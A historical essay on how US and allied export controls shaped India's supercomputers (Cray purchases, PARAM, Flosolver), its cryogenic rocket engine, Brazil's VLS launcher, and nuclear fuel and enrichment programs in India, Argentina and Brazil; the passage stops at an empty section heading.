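The weather service's Cray was one of two that India tried to buy from the United States between the mid-1980s and 1992. American officials turned down the model India first wanted but let it buy a smaller one. They stalled on a later order until India withdrew. Indian engineers had a parallel computer running in December 1986, while the first deal was still under negotiation. These events only partly fit the usual account, which *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (Halan, 1993) relayed from an American newsletter, that India made its own supercomputers because the United States would not sell it any.

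### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted its first supercomputer for forecasting the summer monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days had passed.

Talks had been stuck for a year. American officials feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that Indians would use the computer to design nuclear weapons. India had promised in 1984 not to re-export American technology, but that promise did not cover weapons calculations done in Delhi. The United States wanted its own people to operate the machine and inspect it without notice. India rejected both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. It also refused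 older models, which the head of its computer program compared to something from a "garbage pit", and showed interest in a Japanese machine. In November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the order.

Negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards that December, but the two governments did not sign until 9 October 1987, eleven days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24 and settled for an X-MP/14, which cost about $20 million. Cray had sold that model only to America's Western allies and to the Arabian-American Oil Company. A second agreement set guidelines for future computer sales to India.

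In Cray's model numbers, the first digit was the number of processors and the second was the memory in millions of words, so India got one processor instead of two. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, told the upper house of parliament that the processors were identical and that the smaller machine met India's needs (Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987)). Singh had an interest in defending the deal, but a simple calculation supports his claim about India's needs. Halving the number of processors would at most double the time a forecast took, to ten hours, which is still soon enough to be useful.

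The conditions probably mattered more to Indian scientists than the missing processor. The terms were secret, but the Christian Science Monitor had heard that the Americans were dropping their demands for American operators and surprise inspections. American officials still watched the computer on site after it arrived in 1988, according to *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them* (Siddhartha, 1996), a presentation to Indian industrialists. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that this supervision lasted until 1994. India also had to agree that no other organisation would use the machine, according to a history of the period by the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India's main nuclear laboratory.

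### The Cray that stayed in Wisconsin

The Indian Institute of Science, a research university in Bangalore, wanted a Cray too. Cray built it an X-MP, serial number 1205, for $10 million, but could not get permission to ship it. Auerbach (1993) reported in the Washington Post article *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* that by March 1993 the machine was standing in a Wisconsin factory with its covers off, and Cray was using it to test spare parts. The technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

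Safeguards were again the obstacle. The United States proposed placing Cray representatives at the institute to make sure nobody used the computer for weapons work, and India refused. Cray pointed out that the safeguards on the weather service's computer were working. In May 1992 Indian newspapers had complained that aeronautical engineers were turned away from that computer when they needed urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

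Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, did not think such safeguards could work at a university. In The Washington Post (1990), he wrote that the institute was studying stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion, and that calculating the flow of air around an aircraft is basically the same as calculating it around a missile. An inspector could read every log and still not know which the user had in mind. A weather office was easier to safeguard because a rule admitting only forecasters was simple to state and check. The institute had many departments, and some of their ordinary research was useful for missiles.

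The published dates for this second request conflict. Auerbach wrote that Cray had built the machine three years before, that officials had argued about safeguards for two years, and that the deal fell through in December 1992. Johnston dates the licence request to 1990 and the deal's collapse to 1993, yet describes four years of review. Martin and Raghuram wrote in October 1996 that the denial came seven years earlier, which would be 1989.

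December 1992 is the most reliable date for the end of the request, because Auerbach reported it within three months and had talked to the company. Johnston gives 1993, which is probably the year the story came out. The start date is less certain. Milhollin wrote in April 1990 that the Pentagon had vetoed all the sales then under discussion, including India's, while Reagan was president. If so, some version of the request existed before Reagan left office in January 1989, and Johnston may have counted his four years from then.

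### Flosolver and the defence laboratories

The National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore built India's first parallel computer, the Flosolver, starting in 1986. According to *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, a mid-1990s survey by Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science, the laboratory started the project because its UNIVAC mainframe was too slow for its work on air flow and because laboratories abroad were building parallel computers. The first version had four Intel processors of the kind found in early personal computers.

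Flosolver therefore predates both the refusal of the X-MP/24 and the dispute over the institute's Cray. Export controls may still have influenced it, because the laboratory might not have built it if it could have bought a faster mainframe. But a lack of money seems to have limited the project at least as much. Roddam Narasimha, the laboratory's former director, said in Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) that the laboratory could not get funds earlier for the larger parallel machine it released that year.

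The defence laboratories had a more direct reason to build. In March 1987 V. S. Arunachalam, scientific adviser to the defence minister, told the physicist G. Venkataraman that India's light combat aircraft program needed a supercomputer and that a Cray was not available. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, recalls that he and a colleague moved to Hyderabad by the end of the year to start a laboratory and build a supercomputer there. Arunachalam's request came seven months before the October compromise, which would not have helped the defence laboratories anyway, since the weather service had to keep other users out. BARC faced the same barrier and built its own parallel machine, Anupam, in 1992.

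Venkataraman blames the American embargo for much of what he calls India's computer "drought" in the late 1970s and 1980s. He also blames a shortage of foreign currency, pressure to buy machines from a state-owned Indian manufacturer, and decision-makers who knew little about computers. Looser export controls would not have fixed those three problems.

### Why many processors were easier than one

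A Cray processor was fast because Cray had spent years designing special circuits and packing them closely together. Venkataraman thought India could not imitate such a processor. A parallel computer instead divides a large calculation among many ordinary processors, which Indian engineers could buy from abroad. In a weather forecast, for example, each processor can calculate what happens in one patch of the map and exchange results with the processors handling the neighbouring patches.

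The engineers still had to design the boards, connections and software, but they did not have to make a chip. Each new generation of commercial microprocessors also made their machines faster at little cost.

The difficulty is that few calculations divide perfectly. Suppose a fraction *s* of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest spreads evenly over *N* processors. The gain over a single processor is then:

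*speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)*

If just 2 percent of a program's work has to run in sequence, 256 processors finish it only about 42 times faster than one processor would, a sixth of the ideal speed-up. Sending data between processors slows the program further. A user quoted by Geospatial World found this when processing radar images on Flosolver and on BARC's cluster, where communication between the computers became the bottleneck.

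### PARAM

In 1987 the Indian government decided to build a supercomputer. Patnaik attributes the decision mainly to delays in getting the weather service's Cray and to confidence in Indian engineers. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and 375 million rupees to deliver a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop. Down To Earth reported that an advanced Cray cost about 300 million rupees, so the budget for the whole project was little more than the price of one imported computer. Patnaik converts the budget to $12 million, apparently at a mid-1990s exchange rate. At the 1988 rate it was more than twice that.

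C-DAC started with a small team that knew little about the field. It showed a prototype with 64 processors in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the full version, the PARAM 8000, on time in August 1991. The processors were transputers, British-designed chips with built-in links for connecting to each other. "Only the chips were imported", Patnaik writes. The work took more than 300 person-years, and the software had over a million lines of code.

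A transputer could perform at most 4.25 million floating-point operations a second, so 256 of them had the promised peak of about one gigaflop. In real applications the machine reached 100 to 200 megaflops, or 10 to 20 percent of that peak. Patnaik says many programs sped up well as the engineers added processors, so poor division of the work cannot be the whole explanation, and the individual transputers must often have run far below their rated speed too.

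By early 1992 C-DAC had found the transputers too weak and switched to the Intel i860, an American microprocessor, keeping the transputers to handle communication. A PARAM 8600 with 16 of the Intel chips also ran at 100 to 200 megaflops in practice. Auerbach reported that the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had agreed to buy. This evidently compared peak speeds, since the largest version had a reported peak of 6 gigaflops, and a twenty-eighth of that, about 214 megaflops, is roughly the peak of one X-MP processor. The largest version appears to have had 64 of the Intel chips, so even if it had run four times as fast in practice as the 16-chip model, it would have reached 400 to 800 megaflops, or two to four times the Cray's peak.

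Newer models were still slower than Western machines. By the mid-1990s C-DAC was using American SuperSPARC processors in the PARAM 9000, and a 16-processor version had a peak speed of 0.96 gigaflops. Patnaik gives 4.22 gigaflops for a comparable IBM machine and 5.76 for one from Silicon Graphics. He expected the Indian machines to be cheaper for similar performance.

The defence laboratory's PACE computer used 128 imported Motorola processors, each of which delivered only about a third of a megaflop in large calculations. Venkataraman's team designed its own chip to speed up the arithmetic. The chip ran three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced, but the team had to have it made abroad. The project was delayed, partly because of the foreign factory, and by the time test chips arrived, newer microprocessors were faster than the Motorola processor working with the Indian chip. According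 to Patnaik's figures, the Indian chip raised each processor's useful speed to 0.75 megaflops, while an imported SPARC processor delivered 4.5. Venkataraman concluded that India needed chip factories as well as designers.

PARAM sold modestly. In March 1993 Auerbach counted 14 buyers, including two Russian institutes and universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, and gave a price of $350,000. That October, Down To Earth reported 20 sales in India and four abroad. Three years later Martin and Raghuram found 30 in all, still with only four abroad. Prices must have varied with size, but at $350,000 each, 30 machines would have brought in about $10 million, the same as the price of the one Cray that never left Wisconsin.

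### What the refusal achieved

Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story" for both American business and nonproliferation. Auerbach, who reported the remark, added that India was free to use its own machines for nuclear work and to sell them to Iran, Iraq or Libya. Lisa Kjaer, who handled Cray's trade affairs in Washington, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. She admitted Cray's product was better, but thought it was not by enough to overcome India's anger at losing control over how its scientists used the computer.

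Milhollin drew the opposite conclusion. He said that India's need to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy", and that someone's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. According to Johnston, others who agreed with Milhollin argued that the delay had postponed India's secret work on nuclear weapons. They also argued that since India had to build its own machine, the open market evidently offered no equivalent, so American firms had lost nothing to foreign competitors.

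The commercial damage looks small. Cray lost $10 million, but a buyer with $350,000 to spend on a PARAM would not have spent thirty times as much on a Cray. PARAM's foreign sales stopped growing almost as soon as they began. Resale was a reasonable worry in 1993, but no customer in Iran, Iraq or Libya appears in any of these counts. By Siddhartha's account, the Indian government acted to reduce the risk in April 1995 by adding parallel supercomputers to its own list of goods that needed an export licence.

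Milhollin's claim of vindication is harder to accept as he put it. That India built a computer proves it could not easily buy one, which nobody disputed, but does not show whether a weapon took longer to design. The argument about delay is better and has some technical support. Milhollin had cited a US Energy Department estimate that computers cut the number of physical tests designers needed for the high-explosive part of a nuclear weapon from about 180 in 1955 to fewer than five by 1990. A 1990 Los Alamos report, which Siddhartha cites on the Indian side, concluded that designing nuclear weapons did not require supercomputers. Both can be true, since a country can manage without the computer but may need more tests. India, which had carried out one nuclear test in 1974 and was watched closely, could not easily hold many.

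The delay was shorter for engineers who could rewrite their programs for PARAM. The Cray meant for the institute was ready in 1990, and these engineers had a machine of roughly similar speed from August 1991, before the Cray deal collapsed. Others at the institute had to wait until 1994, when IBM installed a computer there that performed 1.4 billion operations a second, several times the Cray's peak. According to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998), the US Commerce Department licensed that sale and another by Digital Equipment in 1996, even though the British government listed the institute as a buyer for India's missile programs. IBM quadrupled its machine's speed in 1997 without a licence, and the US Customs Service opened an investigation.

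The refusal probably deprived the institute's researchers of convenient access for about four years, after which the institute got a faster American machine. The effect on the weapons designers is much less clear. They worked mainly in other laboratories, which the safeguards would have barred from using the Cray, so it would have helped them only if those safeguards had failed. By 1992 BARC also had a parallel computer that no foreigner could inspect. Johnston cites no measurement to support the claim that the weapons work slowed down, and nobody outside the program was in a position to make one.

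### After the controls eased

In October 1995 the United States raised the limits on computers for civilian buyers in India, as part of the general reform that created the four country tiers. PARAM was at most a minor reason for the change. The reform covered nearly every country and followed years of lobbying by American manufacturers, and Pakistan, which had built nothing like PARAM, received the same limits as India. Siddhartha nevertheless presented the change as a result of India's success, and closed his timeline with the motto "Strength respects strength". American officials did take an interest in Indian machines, and the Office of Naval Research sent someone to a Bangalore conference in 1992 to assess them.

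Under the looser rules, Indian buyers could choose between American and Indian machines, and their choices are a better test of PARAM than its sales under protection. Silicon Graphics, which had just bought Cray, returned to the Indian market in 1996. Martin and Raghuram found the weather forecasting centre planning to buy an advanced Cray. BARC, which had built Anupam because it could not get a Cray, was planning to buy one as well. The head of its computer division said it needed the Cray for high-speed jobs that its own parallel computers could not run without modification.

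Users complained mainly about software. A customer could switch on a Cray and run existing programs, but had to rewrite them for PARAM. Engineers had adapted one of the weather centre's Cray programs for PARAM, Flosolver and Anupam. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on the PARAM version, said its results were not exact, the gain in speed was disappointing and the machine was not stable. He likened the Cray to a product and PARAM to a prototype.

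Bhasin had by then left C-DAC for Silicon Graphics, so he was not neutral. Vijay Bhatkar, who ran C-DAC, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had met the benchmarks anyway. He also accused the Americans of trying to stop India's industry from developing. The choices of the weather centre and BARC are stronger evidence than either man's opinion, because both had Indian machines available, knew them well, and still wanted an American one. The aerospace laboratory's claims for Flosolver deserve similar caution. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reports that Flosolver's developers offered the weather service a standby with the same computing power as the Cray for 5 million rupees, a fortieth of the price. Patnaik puts the useful speed of the latest Flosolver at a little over 15 megaflops.

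C. K. Raju, a former C-DAC scientist, feared that laboratories would neglect their own computers once they could buy Crays, and that the United States would then refuse to sell again. The second fear partly came true. After India's nuclear tests in May 1998, American sanctions law barred sales of controlled technology to the country. In April 2000, members of the lower house of parliament asked about the late delivery of an American supercomputer to the weather forecasting agency (Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Deal* (2000)).

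C-DAC survived, and it had trained people. By the end of 1992 it employed 200 scientists and engineers, and its workshops had taught about as many outsiders to program PARAM. Some of them later worked for its competitors. C-DAC's next target was a teraflop machine, a thousand times faster than the first PARAM's peak. Patnaik's survey gave 1998 as the expected date, but C-DAC did not reach that speed until 2003, according to CIOL's *The supercomputer commodity*. When CIOL wrote some years later, eight of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers were in India. IBM had made six of them, and Indian companies or laboratories had made none.

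### Indian machines and foreign chips today

At the end of 2025 India's fastest supercomputer was AIRAWAT, which Surf Wiki lists as 188th on the TOP500 ranking. C-DAC hosts the machine in Pune. It uses AMD processors and Nvidia AI accelerators, both from American companies. India can therefore assemble and run a large supercomputer, but it still does not make the most important parts.

The Indian Institute of Science, which once waited for a Cray, now offers users PARAM Pravega through its Supercomputer Education and Research Centre. The machine belongs to the series that C-DAC began in 1988 and runs on Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators. The first PARAM used British-designed chips. Over more than thirty years, the series has moved from one foreign supplier to others, and American export rules now apply to its current suppliers' most powerful AI chips.

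## Rocket engines and nuclear fuel: denial of what is hard to make

The engineers who built PARAM could buy microprocessors abroad and concentrate on connecting them. No such market existed for large rocket engines or enriched uranium. Only a few organisations produced either, and their governments decided who could have them. A country that lost its supplier had to master the whole production process, find another government willing to sell, or go without.

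### India's search for an upper-stage engine

In the early 1980s the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) was designing a rocket for observation satellites of about a tonne. It also wanted to launch two-tonne communications satellites towards geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Its engineers concluded that the cheapest way to do so was to replace the rocket's top two stages with a single cryogenic stage.

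A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. This combination gets more thrust from each kilogram of propellant than the alternatives, but hydrogen stays liquid only below about −253 °C. A pump has to force it from its tank into a chamber where it burns at around 3,000 °C. The seals have to hold between neighbouring parts that shrink or expand by different amounts, some of which spin at tens of thousands of revolutions a minute.

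India had passed up earlier chances to learn how to build a cryogenic rocket engine, according to Frontline, an Indian news magazine. In 1971 ISRO set up a cryogenics team, which built a small engine burning kerosene and liquid oxygen, but it closed the project a few years later. In the mid-1970s a French company was teaching Indian engineers to build its Viking engine, which uses propellants that stay liquid at room temperature. The company also offered its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees, but ISRO declined because it did not want to take staff off the Viking work. When ISRO asked for it a decade later, the French price was 10 billion rupees, and India's Finance Ministry refused to pay. Japan would not sell its engine, and talks with the United States failed.

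ISRO estimated that developing a cryogenic engine from scratch would take about 15 years and that importing the technology would cut this to six. In about 1987 it decided to import, although its engineers were preparing their own design. In November 1990 the government approved the Geosynchronous Satellite Launch Vehicle (GSLV), which was to use the Indian engine and first launch in 1995–96. Two months later ISRO found a foreign seller.

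### The Glavkosmos contract

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, agreed to sell India two finished cryogenic stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million. India also had an option on three more stages.

The sale was far outside the MTCR guidelines, although neither country belonged to the regime. The guidelines restrict rocket engines with a total impulse of 1,100 kilonewton-seconds or more. Total impulse is thrust multiplied by burning time. The Soviet engine had a thrust of 7.5 tonnes, or about 73.5 kilonewtons, and burned for roughly 12 minutes:

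*73.5 kN × 720 s ≈ 53,000 kN·s*

That is nearly 50 times the limit. The US Congress had also changed the law in November 1990 to provide for sanctions on anyone who made such a sale. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned his colleagues that sanctions were inevitable and that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure. He later said "no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me".

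The United States imposed sanctions on 11 May 1992, after Russia had inherited the contract. The State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) announced a two-year ban on licensed American exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and US government contracts with them. It offered to consider a waiver if the two organisations ended the deal.

No country used cryogenic engines in ballistic missiles, because the engines take too long to prepare for launch. In a 1995 report on space cooperation with Russia, the Office of Technology Assessment explained that Washington worried less about the engines than about the technology India would receive with them. Some of that technology would help build long-range missiles. The office acknowledged that a missile needs much better guidance than a satellite launcher, since an error of 10 kilometres is tolerable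 for a satellite but not for a warhead. But a government could still develop and test missiles under cover of a space program.

Russia had more to gain from the United States than from India. In September 1993 the United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for goods and services for the space station. It also let Russia launch eight commercial satellites to geostationary orbit by 2000, in addition to one already scheduled. By the end of 1994 a joint venture between Lockheed and Russian companies reportedly had contracts or options for 15 launches, worth more than $1 billion. Yuri Koptev, who led the Russian space negotiators, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring about $600 million and the Indian contract only $350 million, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993). His figure for the Indian contract is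 far higher than $128 million, but the American offer was worth more by either figure. He added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor in the launch market, a remark that must have strengthened Indian suspicions about the motives for the pressure.

On 16 July 1993 a Russian official told the Indian ambassador that Glavkosmos could no longer transfer the technology or the production equipment. The official invoked force majeure, a clause that excuses a party from a contract because of events outside its control. Russia still agreed to deliver finished stages, and under the revised contract India received four stages and two mock-ups for the original price. It later bought three more stages. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reported that Indian scientists said in September 1993 that they already had drawings of the engine from Russian experts. If so, the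 drawings did not save them much time.

### From Russian stages to an Indian one

In 1994 the Indian government approved 3.35 billion rupees for two Indian cryogenic stages. A minister told parliament that testing would take place by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. Some years later, ISRO's chairman expected the stage to be operational by 2003 or 2004, according to Frontline's *The cryogenic quest*. The stage first flew on 15 April 2010.

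The flight failed within seconds of the cryogenic engine's ignition. A booster pump that feeds hydrogen to the engine reached 34,800 revolutions a minute, began to slow after 0.9 seconds and stopped 0.6 seconds later, according to findings by ISRO's investigators reported in the Deccan Herald. The rocket had fallen into the sea, so the investigators worked from the data it had transmitted. They thought either the rotor had jammed at a seal or the turbine casing had burst under pressure and thermal stress.

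ISRO redesigned the pump, and on 5 January 2014 a GSLV with an Indian cryogenic stage put a 1,982-kilogram satellite into the correct transfer orbit. The government told parliament that India was the sixth nation to prove the technology (Lok Sabha, *Cryogenic Technology*, 2014).

Experienced manufacturers had trouble with these stages too. In December 2010 a GSLV failed because ten electrical connectors at the bottom of its Russian stage disconnected, according to the Lok Sabha's *Review of GSLV Programme* (2012). Only two of the six flights that used Russian stages succeeded, according to Frontline, with two of the failures due to the Russian stages and the other two to India's own booster engines. The Indian stage failed again in 2021, when a leaking valve lowered the pressure in the hydrogen tank and the booster pump malfunctioned, according to ISRO's *GSLV-F10/EOS-03 Mission Failure*.

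Comparing the plans with the outcomes gives a first estimate of the delay.

| Milestone | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First GSLV flight | 1995–96 | April 2001, with a Russian stage |
| Own stage, with Soviet technology | About 1997, six years after the contract | None |
| Own stage, without Soviet technology | Test by end of 1998 | First flight April 2010, first success January 2014 |

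In 1991, India could have hoped to have a working stage of its own by about 1997, but it got one about 17 years later than that. Russia's withdrawal explains only part of the delay. The 1997 date relied on ISRO's own estimate of six years, and licensed production of the MiG-21 had shown how far such plans could slip. The first GSLV flight was at least five years late even though Russia supplied the cryogenic stage ready-made. If the technology transfer had also slipped by five years, India would have had its own stage in about 2002, which reduces the delay to 12 years. ISRO was partly responsible for those 12 years, because it would also have finished in about 2002 if it had pressed on with its own engine in 1987 and taken the 15 years it expected.

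The delay for satellite users was shorter because the Russian stages let India start launching in 2001, but the rocket was unreliable and could not lift the heaviest satellites. India put 18 operational geostationary satellites into orbit between 2000 and 2016, 12 of them on foreign rockets, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016). An ISRO official quoted in Business Standard's *GSLV-D5 launch puts India in 'cryo club'* put the price of a foreign launch at $85–90 million. At that price, the 12 launches would have cost a little over $1 billion. India would have paid much of this anyway, because some of the satellites weighed more than three tonnes and the GSLV could lift only about two. The auditors also found that three satellites, worth 6.1 billion rupees, were idle or delayed for six to seven years. They blamed the space department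 for ordering satellites before the rocket had completed its test flights.

India did gain a lasting skill. The Planetary Society's *India enters the big league with new, powerful rocket* reports four consecutive successes for the Indian stage after the 2010 failure. ISRO then built a larger cryogenic engine, with about three times the thrust, for a rocket that can carry heavier satellites.

### Brazil's satellite launcher

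Brazil avoided cryogenic engines by using solid fuel in all four stages of its satellite launcher, the VLS, which was designed to carry 200 kilograms to an orbit 750 kilometres up. The program began in 1979 and drew on the Sonda series of research rockets, which Brazil had developed with American help since the 1960s. The program lacked inertial guidance, the gyroscopes and accelerometers that let a rocket track its position and correct its course.

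*Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) explains why foreign governments had good reason to be suspicious of Brazil's space program. The armed forces ran the program. Two Brazilian companies were turning Sonda technology into ballistic missiles, and one of them, Avibras, sold artillery rockets to Iraq during its war with Iran. Brazilian engineers reportedly helped Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles.

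In 1989 the European launch company Arianespace bid to launch two Brazilian satellites and included Viking engines and the means to manufacture them in its offer. The Bush administration persuaded France to block the transfer. India had acquired the same engine technology about 15 years earlier, before the MTCR existed, and used it in the second stage of its polar rocket. By March 2016 India had launched that rocket 34 times, and only the first launch had failed. India had other advantages, including a civilian space agency, so the Viking cannot account for the whole difference between the two programs.

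In June 1992 the US Commerce Department put the VLS and two Sonda rockets on a list of missile projects. A Brazilian diplomatic cable (Wilson Center, 1992) shows that Brazil's embassy in Washington had obtained the text before publication. A US Defense Department study that year found the VLS particularly weak in inertial navigation and control. Bowen concludes that the embargo had nearly halted the program.

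The VLS finally flew in 1997, so Brazil had evidently found some kind of guidance system. On that flight, one of the rocket's four boosters failed to ignite. On the second attempt, in 1999, the second stage malfunctioned, according to Wisconsin Project's *Brazil Missile Milestones*. On 22 August 2003, days before the planned third launch, a booster ignited on the pad and the explosion killed 21 engineers and technicians.

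According to Flight International, the defence ministry said an electrical flaw had set off the motor, but it also blamed poor funding and lax management. It said decisions by government managers had led to a breakdown in safety procedures, maintenance, training and communication. The cables to the igniters were poorly insulated, and some technicians did not know that colleagues had installed the igniters the day before. The ministry's criticism of Brazilian managers is credible because it could have blamed foreign embargoes instead.

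All three accidents involved the rocket motors or their ignition, where Brazil had decades of experience, rather than the guidance equipment that foreign governments had blocked. The two flights were too short to test that equipment fully. The embargo may have contributed to the accidents indirectly by prolonging the program and using up its money. Brazil never put a satellite into orbit with the VLS.

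### Brazil's entry to the MTCR

By the time of the explosion, Brazil had belonged to the MTCR for nearly eight years. In February 1994 it created a civilian space agency and announced it would follow the regime's guidelines. The Brazilian Senate passed an export control law on 5 October 1995, and the MTCR's members admitted Brazil six days later. Brazil had to end one family of ballistic missile projects but could keep the VLS. A senator said the new law would allow Brazil to acquire sensitive technology from abroad, so at least some of its supporters saw it as accepting export controls in exchange for access to technology.

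Bowen also gives other reasons. The armed forces had handed power to civilians, Argentina had abandoned a rival missile, and Brazil wanted a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Zaborsky's *The Brazilian Export Control System* (2003) likewise traces the controls to Brazil's politics in the 1990s, when the country also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The embargo probably made joining more attractive to a government already moving toward it.

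Brazil benefited from the prospect of MTCR membership before it joined. In May 1995 the United States determined that Russia had transferred missile technology to Brazil, including a method of making carbon-fibre motor cases. American law called for sanctions, as it had when ISRO bought from Russia, but the Clinton administration waived them to encourage Brazil to join. India received no such waiver. The Rajya Sabha's *US Pre-conditions on ISRO* (1994) records that Washington's terms for lifting the sanctions on ISRO included a commitment to export controls in line with the MTCR. The Indian government replied that it would restrain its exports but considered the regime's rules "adhoc and discriminatory". India did not join until 2016, after its own engine had flown.

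Brazil's later gains were modest. European companies looked like possible suppliers of guidance equipment, and in 1996 Brazil signed an agreement with the United States on civilian space cooperation. It also hoped to rent out its launch site at Alcântara, where rockets can carry heavier loads because the site is close to the equator. But each MTCR member still made its own licensing decisions. In 2000 American negotiators accepted launches of US technology from Alcântara only on strict conditions, and they continued to oppose the VLS. A venture to launch Ukrainian rockets from the site ended in 2015 without a launch.

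### Nuclear supplies after India's test

India made the plutonium for its nuclear test of May 1974 in CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Martin's *Canadian Nuclear Cooperation with India & Pakistan* recounts that Canada suspended nuclear cooperation at once and ended it formally in 1976. The cuts that followed mainly affected India's power stations.

The American company General Electric had built two reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply the enriched uranium they needed, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the reactors. In 1978 Congress required foreign buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, including those they had built themselves. India refused. According to a June 1980 report in the papers of a US Senate hearing, President Carter would approve more fuel for Tarapur anyway. But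 the dispute continued, and India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1982) that the United States had proposed in July 1982 that France take over as supplier.

France agreed, and supplied fuel until it too began to insist on full inspection in the early 1990s. China then supplied the fuel, followed by Russia from 2001. Russia stopped in late 2004 in deference to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and resumed in 2006 under an exception for preventing nuclear accidents, according to RFE/RL (2006). Over a quarter of a century, the restrictions on Tarapur mostly changed who supplied the fuel.

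Canada's departure did more damage. It had been helping India build two reactors in Rajasthan and left the second unfinished. Electricity Forum notes that India completed it alone six years later. These reactors use natural uranium but need heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and is hard to make. India had started building heavy-water plants with French and West German equipment. According to Siddhartha's timeline, the suppliers added heavy-water equipment to their control list in 1978, just as the Indian plants were coming into operation.

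The plants apparently did not make enough heavy water. The Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones* reports that from 1982 to 1987 India smuggled in heavy water from the Soviet Union, China and Norway through a German broker, and used it in reactors that made plutonium for weapons.

### India's own reactors

India chose the heavy-water design in 1964, ten years before its first nuclear test. According to *Nuclear Power in India*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, the design suited a country that could not enrich uranium. It also holds the fuel in many narrow tubes, so Indian factories did not have to make a single massive pressure vessel. India was therefore already planning a domestic nuclear industry before the embargo took away its foreign partner.

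Progress was slow. Between 1980 and 1995 India connected seven reactors to the grid, including the one left unfinished in Rajasthan. Their combined capacity was about 1,400 megawatts, roughly the same as one large French reactor of the period. In 1995 Indian reactors produced only 60 percent of what they could have generated by running at full power all year, and their earlier record was among the worst in the world. The World Nuclear Association attributes this to India's technical isolation.

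By 2001–02, while India was still under embargo, the figure had risen to 85 percent. A reactor that made this improvement produced about 40 percent more electricity. India's engineers had learned to run their plants well without foreign help, and in 2005 they brought a much larger reactor, of 540 megawatts, into operation seven months ahead of schedule. They could do less about the shortage of Indian uranium, which cut output again between 2008 and 2010.

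Suppliers lifted most of the restrictions in 2008, and a nuclear agreement between India and the United States took effect that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Fuel arrived quickly, and an official list given to the Lok Sabha includes contracts for 2,000 tonnes of uranium from Russia, 2,100 from Kazakhstan and 300 from France.

Reactor construction hardly sped up after the embargo ended in 2008. India had hoped for 20,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020 but had just under 8,000 in 2026. No Western company has started building a reactor there since the embargo ended, partly because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims for accident damage. If the embargo had been the main obstacle, construction should have sped up more once it ended. The embargo clearly made India's nuclear power more expensive and less productive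 in the 1980s, but India would probably have missed its targets anyway.

### Enrichment in Argentina and Brazil

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons designers prefer about 90 percent. The same kind of plant can enrich uranium to either level, so suppliers guard enrichment technology more closely than reactors.

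The American law of 1978 that obstructed fuel for Tarapur also cut off enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors. That year Argentina began work on a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, which it announced in November 1983 but which never produced much. The timing makes this one of the clearer cases of denial leading to a domestic program, although Argentina's military government also valued nuclear independence for its own sake.

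In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with the means to enrich uranium and to recover plutonium from used fuel. The United States tried to stop the sale. Brazil could not get gas centrifuges, the most efficient enrichment machines, and accepted an unproven German method that used a great deal of electricity and never worked commercially. Only one of the eight reactors went into service.

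From 1979 the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges in a secret program outside the inspections that covered the German equipment. The government announced in 1987 that it could enrich uranium. Other countries' refusal to sell Brazil centrifuges helps explain why the navy built its own, but the navy also wanted fuel for submarines, and parts of the armed forces were interested in a bomb. Brazil might well have had some kind of secret program even if it could have bought centrifuges.

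In 1991 Argentina and Brazil agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants and to admit IAEA inspectors. Brazil kept its centrifuges and now uses them, under inspection, to make part of the fuel for its power stations.

### Delayed weapons and uninspected plants

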